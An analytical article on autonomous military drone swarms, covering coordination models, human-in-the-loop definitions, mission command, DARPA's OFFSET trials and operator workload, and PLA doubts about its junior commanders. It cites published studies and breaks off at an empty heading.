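# Autonomous drone swarms, military command and human decision-making

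## What a drone swarm is, and what junior commanders do

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. People assign tasks to the whole group instead of flying each drone individually. Researchers took the idea from ants, bees and flocking birds, which follow simple local rules that together produce behaviour no single animal could manage. Armed forces want swarms to search large areas, protect ships and convoys, and attack air defences with more aircraft than the defenders can shoot down. Companies or armed forces in the United States, China, Britain and Turkey have announced or demonstrated military versions.

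One person cannot steer a hundred aircraft by hand, so software and the earlier choices of engineers and planners determine most of what the drones do in the air. In an ordinary ground force, many such choices are made by junior commanders, the sergeants, lieutenants and captains who lead a section, platoon or company in contact with the enemy. Armies differ a great deal in how much they let these commanders decide, so any army that adopts swarms already has its own habits about who may decide what.

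### Light shows, piloted groups and swarms

Hundreds of drones flying in formation in a light show are usually not a swarm, although they look like one. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes Intel's show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, where an external computer commanded each of 1,218 drones and the drones decided nothing. This behaviour is pre-programmed, meaning that people fix the actions before launch and the actions change in response to events only if a written rule provides for it. Such rules can look clever. In a 2017 show in China, drones that fell out of step with the other 1,100 or so reportedly landed on their own, following a rule written in advance for that fault.

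In a remotely piloted group, every aircraft has its own pilot, and any coordination is between the pilots. This takes a lot of people. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping one Predator, a large American surveillance and strike drone, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people.

A person gives a drone swarm a task, and the drones divide it among themselves. Their behaviour is autonomous, meaning that they choose their actions in flight based on what they sense, within goals and limits that people set. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones that a combat aircraft released in flight, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their paths as they flew, so the planners had to specify a box of airspace instead.

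Sources disagree about what counts as a drone swarm. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), from the US Congress's audit office, requires at least three drones and accepts predefined flight paths as one way of controlling them. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, use a stricter definition and argue that no one has a true swarm. They imagine 500 Blue drones flying scripted formations under one operator, each attacking the nearest enemy, against 500 Red drones that share one picture of the battle and assign themselves one target each. They count only Red as a swarm, and they also exclude groups that follow a lead drone. The technical distinction is real, though Bates runs a company that sells the kind of software Red would need. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, prefers the label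 "single operator, multi-platform" for current technology and finds no swarming on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's looser working definition, robots that coordinate their actions towards a common goal, is more useful for questions of command. It excludes the light show but includes the group with a lead drone. That seems right, because an officer who tasks fifty drones gives up control of the individual aircraft whether or not one of them leads the rest.

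People shape both pre-programmed and autonomous behaviour before the fight, either by writing a route or by training software and setting its limits. This similarity matters more to a commander than the difference between them, and both can be called "designed behaviour".

### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger turned defence analyst, supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use. In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), he argued that cooperating robots would bring more mass, coordination and speed to the battlefield. His *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) set out four models of coordination, from most to least centralized.

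| Model | How the drones divide the work | Communications needed | What a person can see | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | One planner gives every drone its own task | High bandwidth to and from the planner | The whole plan, in one place | Any part of it, down to one drone |
| Hierarchical | Lead drones direct small groups, and higher controllers direct the leads | Links up and down the chain | Each group's task, and whatever detail the leads pass up | Group tasks, with a delay that grows with the swarm |
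| Consensus | Drones exchange votes or bids until they settle on one answer | Low bandwidth between drones | The outcome, if a link home exists | Goals, and the weights in the bidding |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to its neighbours and surroundings | No direct messages; drones observe one another | The movement of the group | Rules, goals and boundaries, mostly before launch |

In centralized coordination, a central planner directs the drones, much as air traffic control directs aircraft. Losing the planner can cripple the whole swarm. Engineers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which drone takes over if the lead drone goes down, such as the one with the lowest tail number, but the replacement must carry the necessary computer.

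An auction is the easiest form of consensus to understand. Each drone scores how well suited it is to a task, based on its distance, fuel and payload, and broadcasts the score. The drone with the best score takes the task and drops out, and the rest bid for the next one. No drone needs complete information, and the messages are short.

Drones that rely on emergent coordination exchange no messages, so enemy jammers have none to interrupt. The standard illustration is the "boid" model of the computer scientist Craig Reynolds, in which each simulated bird follows three rules: avoid collisions, match the speed of the others, and stay close to them. The birds form a flock, although no rule describes one.

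According to Scharre, a decentralized swarm reacts faster to its immediate surroundings, but it may need many rounds of adjustment to reach the best overall solution, which a central planner with good communication links can find sooner. He also concedes that people may not be able to predict the specific actions of an entirely decentralized swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli find the same pattern when they rank control designs, with simpler designs generally making the swarm more predictable. Their exception is a design in which every drone carries a library of set behaviours and a person, or a sensor reading, selects one. They compare it to an army's standing procedures. The swarm stays predictable, but the library may not contain the behaviour a situation calls for.

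Real systems can combine these approaches. Scharre suggests emergent coordination for close manoeuvre, a central planner for moving whole groups, and people for the larger decisions. The people can divide their work, with one monitoring the condition of the aircraft, another setting goals and a third approving the use of force.

### In, on and outside the loop

How drones coordinate doesn't determine whether a person has to approve their attacks. Military writers refer to the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing as a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A human on the loop can watch and intervene, and a human outside the loop takes no part after launch. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons bases these distinctions on the operator's role, not on how advanced the weapon is. A crude drone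 that dives at the first radar signal it detects may therefore attack without a person's approval, even when a very sophisticated swarm needs it.

The American definition of a "human in the loop" is looser than the slogan suggests. According to the text quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), a weapon meets the definition if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An officer who selects an air-defence battery as a group and lets the drones divide its vehicles among themselves is arguably still in the loop, even though the officer has given only one approval.

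A person on the loop may also have very little control. Human Rights Watch treats a supervised weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. For example, someone supervising 48 drones that all strike within a minute has a little over a second for each.

### Mission command and centralized command

Long before drones, armies had to decide how far a subordinate may act without asking. In mission command, the superior sets the aim and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. The practice comes from the Prussian and German armies, which called it *Auftragstaktik*, "mission tactics". Kikuchi (2025), in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, traces it into American doctrine: the US Army took it up in the 1980s for fast-moving battles, the Marine Corps adopted it in its reforms after Vietnam, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan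 revived the Army's interest. The case for mission command is that no plan covers everything, the officer at the front often sees more than headquarters does, and the enemy may cut the radio.

The superior's main tool is commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result wanted. American doctrine expects commanders to write it themselves rather than leave it to their staff, and subordinates typically need to understand the intent of commanders two levels up. Knowing the intent helps them adapt when a plan fails. If a lieutenant is ordered to hold a bridge so that the brigade can cross by noon, but finds the bridge already down, the lieutenant can look for another place to cross. An order only to hold the bridge would not explain that the brigade needed to cross.

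This kind of discretion requires the superior to trust the subordinate's judgement, and the subordinate to trust that the superior will stand by a reasonable decision that turns out badly. Kikuchi adds that such trust forms only through repeated close contact.

In centralized command, superiors also decide the method, and subordinates ask before departing from it. The practice did not originate in any one place. Kikuchi cites the historian Martin van Creveld, who explained it as senior commanders reducing their own uncertainty by taking decisions away from subordinates, who then become less certain themselves. There are also good reasons to centralize. One explanation for the American defeat at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in February 1943 was that ground commanders each controlled their own air units, so the force as a whole used its aircraft badly. Aircraft are scarce, and someone has to coordinate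 them when one bombing mission may depend on a tanker and a radar plane from different bases.

Practice can differ from doctrine in either system. The US Army Air Forces wrote central control of airpower into doctrine within months of Kasserine, but competing commanders kept dividing American airpower through the Vietnam War, and the dispute ended only after the Gulf War of 1991. In forces that claim mission command, the problem is too much central control. Better communications let a general direct a platoon from far away, and commanders who do not trust their subordinates tend to prescribe the method in detail. Observers often remark that the Marine Corps practises mission command better than the much larger Army, which Kikuchi attributes to cohesion. The US Navy and Air Force formally adopted mission command only after 2010, partly out of fear that China or Russia would disrupt their communications,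 and their newer plans for massing fire still favour central control. An army's manual is therefore weak evidence of what its lieutenants may do, though these examples do not measure how often platoon leaders get to choose.

Designed behaviour partly resembles each tradition. People far from the fight settle the method in advance, as under centralized command. Once the drones are flying, though, they can depart from the expected course without anyone asking a superior, which looks more like mission command. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force captain, thinks that which tradition prevails depends on the engineering. He argues that a light-show design cannot take a mission-type order because it needs a specific order for every drone at every moment, while drones that can navigate and avoid one another unaided can take one and carry on with it when the link fails. He doubts that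 his own service will ask for such drones unprompted, since designers and senior leaders want precise and predictable execution.

However, Enloe's idea of a mission includes fairly little. His examples are the swarm's size, fuel limits, manoeuvre techniques, and an instruction to fly around a third country's airspace.

### The work of a junior commander

A lieutenant's mission contains a good deal more, because a junior commander in contact with the enemy does several jobs at once. He or she

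- reads the situation, including whatever is oddly missing from it;
- interprets the superior's intent when the order no longer fits;
- allocates means: who moves, who fires, what stays in reserve;
- handles surprises that no plan mentioned;
- judges whether an attack is lawful, which means asking who else is near the target;
- leads people who may be frightened, exhausted or hurt;
- reports upward, and picks out what the superior needs to know.

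Software has advanced most in allocating means. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that a swarm in flight arguably exercises tactical control over its own members, meaning the detailed local direction of movement. Intent is harder for software to handle. In 2020 they thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". In trials, a swarm could follow an order to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them, provided that a programmer had first defined "red thing" and "protective boundary". Software that interprets ordinary language has improved enormously since then, but somebody still has to decide what counts as having taken the hill and what losses would be acceptable.

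Scharre is more hopeful about simple guidance. He gives the example of the 1944 Normandy airdrop, which scattered American paratroopers far from their planned positions. Small groups of them still fought effectively with guidance along the lines of "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you". That was enough for soldiers, who filled in the exceptions themselves, but it would be disastrous as a rule for a machine, which would also shoot French farmers because they were not dressed like paratroopers.

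In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, an interview in Army AL&T, Scharre describes a division of labour that would avoid the difficulty. People think about the mission, and robots perform discrete tasks in pursuit of it. This works as long as each task stays discrete once it is under way.

### A hypothetical case: 48 drones and a hospital

Suppose that at 06:00 a battalion orders 48 drones to destroy an air-defence battery of six vehicles. The battery could shoot down transport helicopters that will fly up the valley at 07:00. At 06:10 the battery drives three kilometres and parks beside a hospital. The drones are programmed to recognize the six vehicles, search an area ten kilometres across, and confirm a target after four matching sightings, but they have no data on where hospitals are.

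Drones that could only follow a pre-programmed route would fly to the old coordinates and strike an empty field, or anyone who had since walked into it. The battery would survive and endanger the helicopters.

With centralized coordination, the drones send pictures to the planner, which locates the vehicles and assigns eight drones to each. If the link holds, the operator sees that plan on one screen before any drone dives. The operator may notice a row of ambulances in the video and can then stop the whole attack with one command. If jamming cuts the drones off from the planner, they do whatever their designers chose for that event, which might be circling, flying home or finishing the last task.

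A hierarchical swarm might fly as four groups of twelve drones. The nearest group finds the battery, its lead drone assigns the vehicles as targets, and the attack can begin before the report reaches the operator. When the operator reads that group three has found the battery and is attacking, there is still time to hold back the other 36 drones, but perhaps not the twelve in that group.

Under consensus, four drones match the vehicles, which confirms the target under the rule, and an auction allocates it among the drones. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all four run the same recognition program. If it mistakes a generator truck for a launcher in this light, they will probably all make the same error. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, one fault that affects every unit at once because all run the same software or depend on the same input. Here the drones happen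 to be right about the vehicles, but they never consider the hospital because nobody made it something they could vote on.

In the emergent version, nothing assigns a target. Each drone steers towards the battery's radar signal and stays near its neighbours, the swarm drifts over the hospital car park, and drones dive as they come within range. An operator who spots the hospital could broadcast a smaller search area, if the designers fitted a receiver and the signal gets through. Otherwise, no one can change anything after launch.

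Any sensible design would include a map of hospitals and forbid strikes within, say, 300 metres of them. That rule would have prevented the attack here under all four models. But it would not protect a clinic that opened last week in a school and is not on the map, and an opponent who learned of the rule could park every battery next to a ward. The rule also doesn't specify what the 48 drones should do next, with twenty minutes of flight left and the helicopters due at seven.

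The order "destroy the battery" did not include its purpose, but a lieutenant who knew why the battalion wanted the battery gone might see other options. The drones could circle in plain view, in the hope that the crew would keep the radar off until the helicopters had passed. They could wait for the battery to move again. Or the lieutenant could ask the battalion to delay the flight. The lieutenant might also fail, by trusting the same out-of-date map or by not looking closely at the video. Under centralized command, he or she would have to ask before changing the plan, while the drones used up their fuel.

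All four models allocate means, probably better than a lieutenant with a map and a radio. In reading the situation, they look only for what somebody decided they should look for, and they report only what somebody decided they should send. The designers had foreseen the battery's move but not the hospital. No rule in the example interprets the purpose of the order. There is also no rule that weighs harm to patients and staff against the military gain, as the law of armed conflict requires before an attack that may harm civilians. The 300-metre limit only settles that judgement in advance, and it is the same for a full hospital and an evacuated one. There are no people to lead inside the swarm, but somebody still has to tell the helicopter crews that the battery is there.

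## DARPA's OFFSET trials: one person in charge of a hundred robots

From 2017 to 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, ran the OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. Two teams, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, each had to build a swarm that needed very few commanders and test it at army training sites. OFFSET is still the best-documented field test of its kind. Both teams published long accounts of how their systems worked, and the Raytheon BBN team also attached sensors to its commanders to estimate their workload.

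DARPA designed OFFSET for small infantry units, which would send 250 or more air and ground robots into a town before entering it themselves. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the goal was a set of "swarm tactics" that would carry out a commander's intent through algorithms the robots could run.

The final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues (2023) give the Northrop Grumman team's account in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponized disease in the town, and the swarm had to search the town for certain "high-value targets" and secure them.

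### Why people command groups

The number of robots one person can manage without the robots' performance falling is known as fan-out. Taranta and colleagues explain how to estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. Once the operator has dealt with the first robot, there is one neglect time to spend on others before the first needs attention again. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of others, and the first robot makes one more:

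fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and takes 15 seconds to instruct, the operator can look after four others in the meantime, so the fan-out is 5. To manage 100 robots at 15 seconds each, the operator would have to leave each one alone for 99 × 15 = 1,485 seconds, or about 25 minutes. The Raytheon BBN team's drones flew for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so many would have landed before their turn came.

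Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes identical robots that need help one at a time and leaves out the time needed to notice which robot is in trouble. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one operator could handle eight to twelve robots. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) caution in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that no universal limit exists, because the number depends on the task, the controls and what the robots can do unaided.

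The solution is to give one instruction to many robots. Suppose an operator can instruct a group of ten in 30 seconds. A hundred robots then make ten groups, and each group has to operate without the operator's attention for four and a half minutes, which is within the robots' battery life. This only works if the robots in a group can coordinate on their own. Taranta and colleagues describe two robots pushing a box by its corners, where the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. Two robots that depend on each other like this can take more than twice the attention of one.

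### From a tactic to individual vehicles

Both OFFSET teams therefore gave their operators a library of tactics, ready-made group behaviours such as searching a building, following a route or forming a cordon. In the US Army article *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, Steinquest (2021) reports that the library held dozens of manoeuvres and that the designers wanted to replicate the orders a unit commander gives to soldiers.

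Raytheon BBN's "swarm commander" wore a virtual reality headset and stood over a three-dimensional model of the town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe how the commander inspected the outside of a building by pointing a hand controller at it and choosing a tactic called "Surveil". The commander could name particular vehicles or a labelled group, but the quickest way was to leave the choice to a central program, the dispatcher. The dispatcher looked for nearby vehicles with the right equipment, in this case several drones with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera. Each drone then planned its own route, climbed above the rooftops and came down at the building. When a battery ran low, another drone could take over. If the attempt failed, a synthetic voice announced "Surveil failed", and the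 commander had to find another approach.

The Northrop Grumman operator gave orders by drawing symbols on a laptop map. A circle, for example, called up an overhead scan, and the operator then set the area, altitude and number of drones. The software split the scan into jobs and auctioned them among the robots, and a central program compared the bids and assigned the jobs. Taranta and colleagues preferred a central program because it let the operator see which robots would take a task and kept radio traffic down. They admit that nobody could command the swarm if that program failed. Another company, Heron Systems, fitted the same robots with a decentralized auction, which let robots out of the operator's reach receive tasks through their neighbours.

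In Scharre's terms, both teams relied mainly on central planning to divide the work and let the robots find their own routes. Taranta and colleagues concede that "multi-robot system" describes theirs more accurately than "swarm".

Operators could also chain tactics together, with instructions such as "if the scan fails, do this instead". One mission at Fort Campbell began with three fixed-wing drones scanning the town. A minute later quadcopters started three scans at lower altitude, and a minute after that the ground robots drove north along two routes. The operator set every available robot to work using nine tactics and fourteen markings on the map.

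*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), which also came out of OFFSET, describes another way to command a group. The user draws on a touchscreen where the swarm should gather and where it should thin out. Each rover receives the drawing and moves to help match it, so the user does not have to allocate vehicles.

Each tactic that Taranta and colleagues list is a method with parameters for things like place, height, duration and number of robots, but none for its purpose. A swarm that couldn't get near a building would therefore try the one opposite only if someone had thought of that and drawn it into the chain. The libraries achieved much of DARPA's goal of tactics that implement a commander's intent, but people still had to translate the intent into tactics, and do so again whenever the situation changed.

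### What people settled before launch

The Raytheon BBN team did much of the translating in advance, building each mission plan and testing it in a simulator. A plan typically had phases for gathering information, locating the target and securing it. The commander decided when to start each phase but could not change the plan during the mission. One commander told Adams and colleagues that there was "no real mechanism" for amending it. When something unexpected happened, the commander issued separate tactics.

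Other choices followed standing rules. A ground robot "neutralized" by a simulated bomb or gunman drove to a medic if the swarm had already found one, and otherwise returned to the launch area. Neutralized drones flew home. Ground robots that finished a task stayed where they were until someone gave them another.

The teams also knew the site in advance. Northrop Grumman's engineers had modelled the buildings from floor plans and a site visit, and at the start of each run they loaded the positions of kerbs, walls and power lines. Trees were missing from this data, so the operator drew no-go zones around them by hand. The team had about an hour before each mission to lay out the robots and agree on a plan.

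The organizers deliberately made the enemy easy to recognize. They put up 1,901 AprilTags, printed markers like square barcodes, to represent hostile fighters, civilians, bombs, medics and so on. A robot read the number on a tag and looked up its meaning. Some tags had transmitters that could disable a robot, but only 26 of the 1,901 tags were dynamic, and nobody in the town was trying to outwit the swarm. Adams and colleagues expect that a system recognizing real people and objects would make more mistakes and could give the commander more to do.

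The Raytheon BBN commander saw very little of what the robots' cameras captured. Shane Clark, who led that team, told Popular Science (*An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*) that the robots never sent back a raw picture, only a notification of what it showed, such as a door or a hazard. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the network could carry few of them. In the hypothetical case of the battery beside the hospital, an operator watching video might have noticed the ambulances, but this commander would have learned of them only if someone had made a tag for ambulances.

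### Measuring the commanders' workload

Adams and colleagues, whose two employers were part of the Raytheon BBN team, studied the team's two swarm commanders at Fort Campbell. Both commanders had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and normally used the headset for three to eight hours a week. The researchers collected data during twelve shifts. Eight took place in the mock town, and the other four took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles because of rain.

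The commanders wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds an algorithm used these readings to estimate the commander's workload from thinking, listening, speaking and physical effort, added a value for visual load and combined them into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes the experimenter also asked the commanders to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue.

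Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. Adams and colleagues report the overload share as 3.2 percent, though 377 out of 12,181 is 3.1 percent. At one estimate every five seconds, the overload estimates cover about half an hour out of 17 hours.

The equipment had important gaps. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual load and instead used an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. That average doesn't rise when the display fills with icons, and one of the two commanders considered vision the largest part of the work. Microphone problems led the researchers to fill in speech values for some shifts the same way. The noise meter kept failing, so they replaced its bad readings with random values from a realistic range. Stress also raises the heart rate, which made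 the algorithm report heavy physical effort when a commander was mostly standing still. The algorithm may therefore have missed some overload and mistaken some stress for workload. The 3 percent figure is rough, and it measures effort rather than the quality of the commanders' decisions.

### What overloaded them

The number of robots explains surprisingly little. The table compares five of the twelve shifts, using percentages calculated from Adams and colleagues' counts.

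| Shift, November 2021 | Vehicles assigned to the shift | Estimates in overload | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) | Conference room |
| 14th, 08:00 | About 90 real, up to 118 simulated | 12 of 2,217 (0.5%) | One of the longest shifts |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, later 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) | Official visitors watching |
| 17th, 12:00 | 81 real after a restart, up to 125 simulated | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) | Network failures, strong wind |
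| 18th, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 | Two commanders, only one of them measured |

The highest rate came in a warm room with 26 simulated vehicles. The cause is unclear because Adams and colleagues published detailed timelines for only three other shifts. Comparisons between single shifts are weak evidence, since the data cover only two people and many readings are missing. Still, if the number of vehicles were the main burden, the highest rates should have come in the shifts with the most vehicles.

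The timelines suggest that clearing jams and working out the robots' condition mattered more. On the 16th the team launched everything at once to impress its visitors. Dozens of vehicles blocked one another's paths, and the commander stepped in early instead of waiting for them to free themselves. The highest score of the whole study came a few minutes later, when the commander was trying to work out which drones were still stuck, and whether the ones flying back had finished their tasks or been "shot". The day's longest stretch of overload, more than three and a half minutes, had a similar cause, as the commander was counting how many robots still worked and how many needed new batteries.

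On the 17th the swarm's mobile network broke down repeatedly. The longest overload in the study, four and a quarter minutes, came while the commander was creating tactics and trying to send them through a system that wasn't working. Later in the shift, older drones began to fall, probably because of the wind. The commander's display had stopped showing where the vehicles were, and colleagues were asking for the drones to return before there was any way to order them back.

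Afterwards one commander described feeling "red lined" when the job required picking vehicles one at a time. Real and simulated drones shared one pool, and the dispatcher would assign either kind. When only simulated drones were supposed to launch, the commander had to select each one by hand, because starting a real one by mistake could have hurt staff nearby. The tactic library saves attention only while the commander can trust the automatic choice. Otherwise the commander has to attend to drones individually, which limits how many one person can control.

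The commanders were mostly trying to find out what their own side was doing, and none of this was tactical work in the usual sense. In a platoon, section leaders would deal with a vehicle stuck in a lane and tell the lieutenant only if it mattered. The robots could clear some blockages themselves, but the commander had to deal with the rest, with no one in between to judge which problems needed the commander's attention.

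### Counting the robots and the people

Janes reported before the final exercise that both companies intended to have a single operator control more than 200 robots. Northrop Grumman came closer, with one operator using 174 at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The robots were mainly searching. The ground robots couldn't determine their position precisely enough to get through doorways, so the team took part mostly in the opening phase of the scenario and attempted few of the later assaults. The swarm searched well, finding 600 tags in about 20 minutes in one run with 100 robots.

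For Raytheon BBN, Popular Science reported one person directing 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones, but none of the vehicle counts that Adams and colleagues give for fourteen shifts quite matches. One commander was due to have 118 real vehicles on the 17th, but the network failed and the shift restarted with 81. The shift with 140 vehicles had two commanders. On the 16th a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but only 91 real ones were available, so at least twelve were simulated. A fair summary is that one person supervised roughly 90 real robots, many of which were on the ground, blocked or out of action at any given moment.

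In DARPA's largest deployment, two teams ran separate swarms totaling more than 300 robots. The teams divided the town between them and had no direct contact. Raytheon BBN's two commanders split their team's half into east and west and talked to each other across the room. One found the work lighter than usual, but the other found it heavier because it involved more talking and working out whose drones were doing what near the boundary.

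Behind each of these operators stood a good many other people. Taranta and colleagues list theirs:

- a swarm commander, who made the plan and changed it as the mission went on but did not touch the controls;
- a swarm operator, who turned the plan into tactics;
- a health engineer, who watched for faults in the robots and the network;
- a field operations officer;
- eight or nine people who laid out, recovered and repaired robots and kept the area safe;
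- a network engineer from the company that supplied the radios.

This makes 13 or 14 people for 174 robots, or about one person for every 12 or 13. Adams and colleagues describe the jobs on the Raytheon BBN side but don't say how many people did them. Staff set up the dispatcher, watched for runaway drones, changed batteries and walked through the launch area with a device that "revived" neutralized drones. The experimenter relayed radio messages for the commander, which reduced the workload the study was meant to measure. Another team member chose the plan and tactics and passed them on by voice, so Raytheon BBN's "swarm commander" was closer to what Northrop Grumman called an operator.

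Timothy Chung, who managed OFFSET for DARPA, described a more modest arrangement than the headlines did. He told Steinquest that he wanted "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander". One of his earlier projects had put a team of two in charge of fifty drones. In the same article, John Watson, who ran training at Fort Campbell, said that searching the mock town would take at least a company of soldiers, but only one person with a fully developed swarm. Even fourteen people would be far fewer than a company.

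Taranta and colleagues expect the support jobs to shrink as the hardware improves, which is plausible for some of them. Another company at the trial, Sentien Robotics, showed a trailer that launches, recovers and charges up to 80 drones without help, although it gets congested when many have to take off together. Better hardware seems less likely to replace the person who decides what the swarm should do next, or the engineer who works out why twenty robots have stopped responding.

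### Research since 2021

Engineers commanded the swarms in the final trial. DARPA scheduled the next step, handing the controls to a soldier, for February 2022 at an army experiment at Fort Benning, Georgia. OFFSET showed that people who had spent four years building a system could run it for up to three and a half hours at a stretch, but not that a tired sergeant with a few weeks' training could do the same.

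Later studies of swarm operators have been smaller, but they fit the pattern at Fort Campbell. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) measured the heart rate and skin response of 18 volunteers who directed a swarm with the help of a large language model, software that can turn ordinary language into a sequence of tasks. The volunteers were calmer when a sequence ran without them, and their stress rose when it failed and they had to ask the language model for another.

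Hunt and colleagues studied how people respond when a swarm's size keeps changing, as it constantly did for OFFSET's commanders. They showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. After the swarm shrank slightly, participants tended to report at least as much workload as when its size had stayed the same, as if the effort of the larger swarm had carried over. They made more mistakes when the swarm grew by eight or more drones at once. This suggests that losing a few drones doesn't immediately make a commander's job easier. However, the task was very simple, and software can already spot a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues expect real operators to spend most of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems, which the study did not test.

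Researchers are still working toward the small number of operators that DARPA had in mind. In George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots*, engineers working on an Army award that runs until 2028 say they want "one or two people" to manage hundreds of robots, and they describe human attention as the bottleneck. They are building software assistants that interpret data and help assign tasks. Much of their work is deciding how much to show the operator, who can't use all the information at once.

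## China's swarms and the army's doubts about its junior officers

The OFFSET swarms still needed people to turn a commander's intent into tactics. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have complained for years that many of their commanders do this badly. Several foreign analysts think the PLA could use swarms to get around this problem, because a swarm can adapt to local events without the PLA having to give a lieutenant any discretion.

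According to this argument, PLA commanders lack the skills to lead modern combat, and the PLA has fought no war since the late 1970s in which they could have learned them. The Chinese Communist Party, to which the PLA belongs, wants tight control over its officers, which discourages them from taking initiative. Drones respond to events only in ways their designers have allowed, so, the argument goes, a swarm would react quickly at the front while people the party can supervise kept making the important choices.

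The PLA's own publications support the claims about skills and experience. Outsiders supply most of the rest.

### The Five Incapables

Blasko (2019), in *PLA Weaknesses and Xi’s Concerns about PLA Capabilities*, gave a commission of the US Congress a catalogue of the PLA's criticisms of itself. Blasko, a retired US Army officer, drew them from Chinese-language military newspapers, where they usually appear as numbered slogans. The "Five Incapables", from 2015, is the most specific. It holds that some commanders cannot

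- judge the situation;
- understand the intention of higher authorities;
- make operational decisions;
- deploy troops;
- deal with unexpected situations.

This covers most of a junior commander's work, apart from leading frightened people and judging whether an attack is lawful. But the slogan gives neither the number nor the rank of the commanders who fail. Blasko notes that officers need these five skills at every level of command, so the criticism applies to colonels as much as to lieutenants. He infers from the slogan's constant repetition that "some" commanders means too many.

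An older slogan, the "Two Inabilities", was revived in 2013. It holds that the PLA cannot fight a modern war well enough and that officers at all levels, not just junior ones, cannot command one well enough. In December 2018 the PLA's newspaper reported Xi Jinping's view that the problem persisted because of the management system, the joint command system, the force structure and slow policy reform. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces. A swarm would not fix any of the four causes he listed.

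Blasko takes the criticism seriously because the PLA writes it for its own members. It rarely appears in English, and units probably discuss it in compulsory political training. However, the amount of criticism is a poor measure of how serious the problems are, because once superiors began to reward units for finding problems, some units found them for show. These were often the same problems as the year before, and the military press calls the practice a "problem show".

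### No recent war, and close party control

The PLA press also warns of the "peace disease", in which soldiers who don't expect to fight take shortcuts in training. Blasko cites a count of about 565 uses of this and two related phrases in the PLA's newspaper between 2012 and mid-2018. In 2009 General Zhang Youxia, then a regional commander, said the PLA's gap with foreign armies was growing daily because those armies were fighting and the PLA was not.

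In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang, who had risen to vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 remains, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

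The purge is good evidence that Xi distrusts his generals, but it shows much less about his view of lieutenants. It may still affect them. According to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), the official charges included endangering the party's absolute control and undermining the system that makes Xi the final authority. Junior officers who read these charges have little reason to depart from an order on their own judgement. Outside analysts disagree about whether Xi purged the generals over military capability or internal politics.

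The PLA has tried to improve the training of its sergeants. Small Wars Journal's *The Limits of China’s NCO Corps and Future Warfare* (2026) argues that sergeants now have better technical skills but still work in a centralized leadership culture, which may cause trouble when communications fail and subordinates have to act alone.

Party control hasn't always had this effect. Another article in Small Wars Journal, on Chinese infantry tactics, attributes the PLA's successes against Japan, in the civil war and in Korea to battle-hardened soldiers who improvised and used disciplined initiative. The party commanded those soldiers too, but they had years of fighting in which to learn their trade and earn their superiors' trust. Today's PLA lacks that combat experience, which may matter more than party control.

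### Who makes the argument

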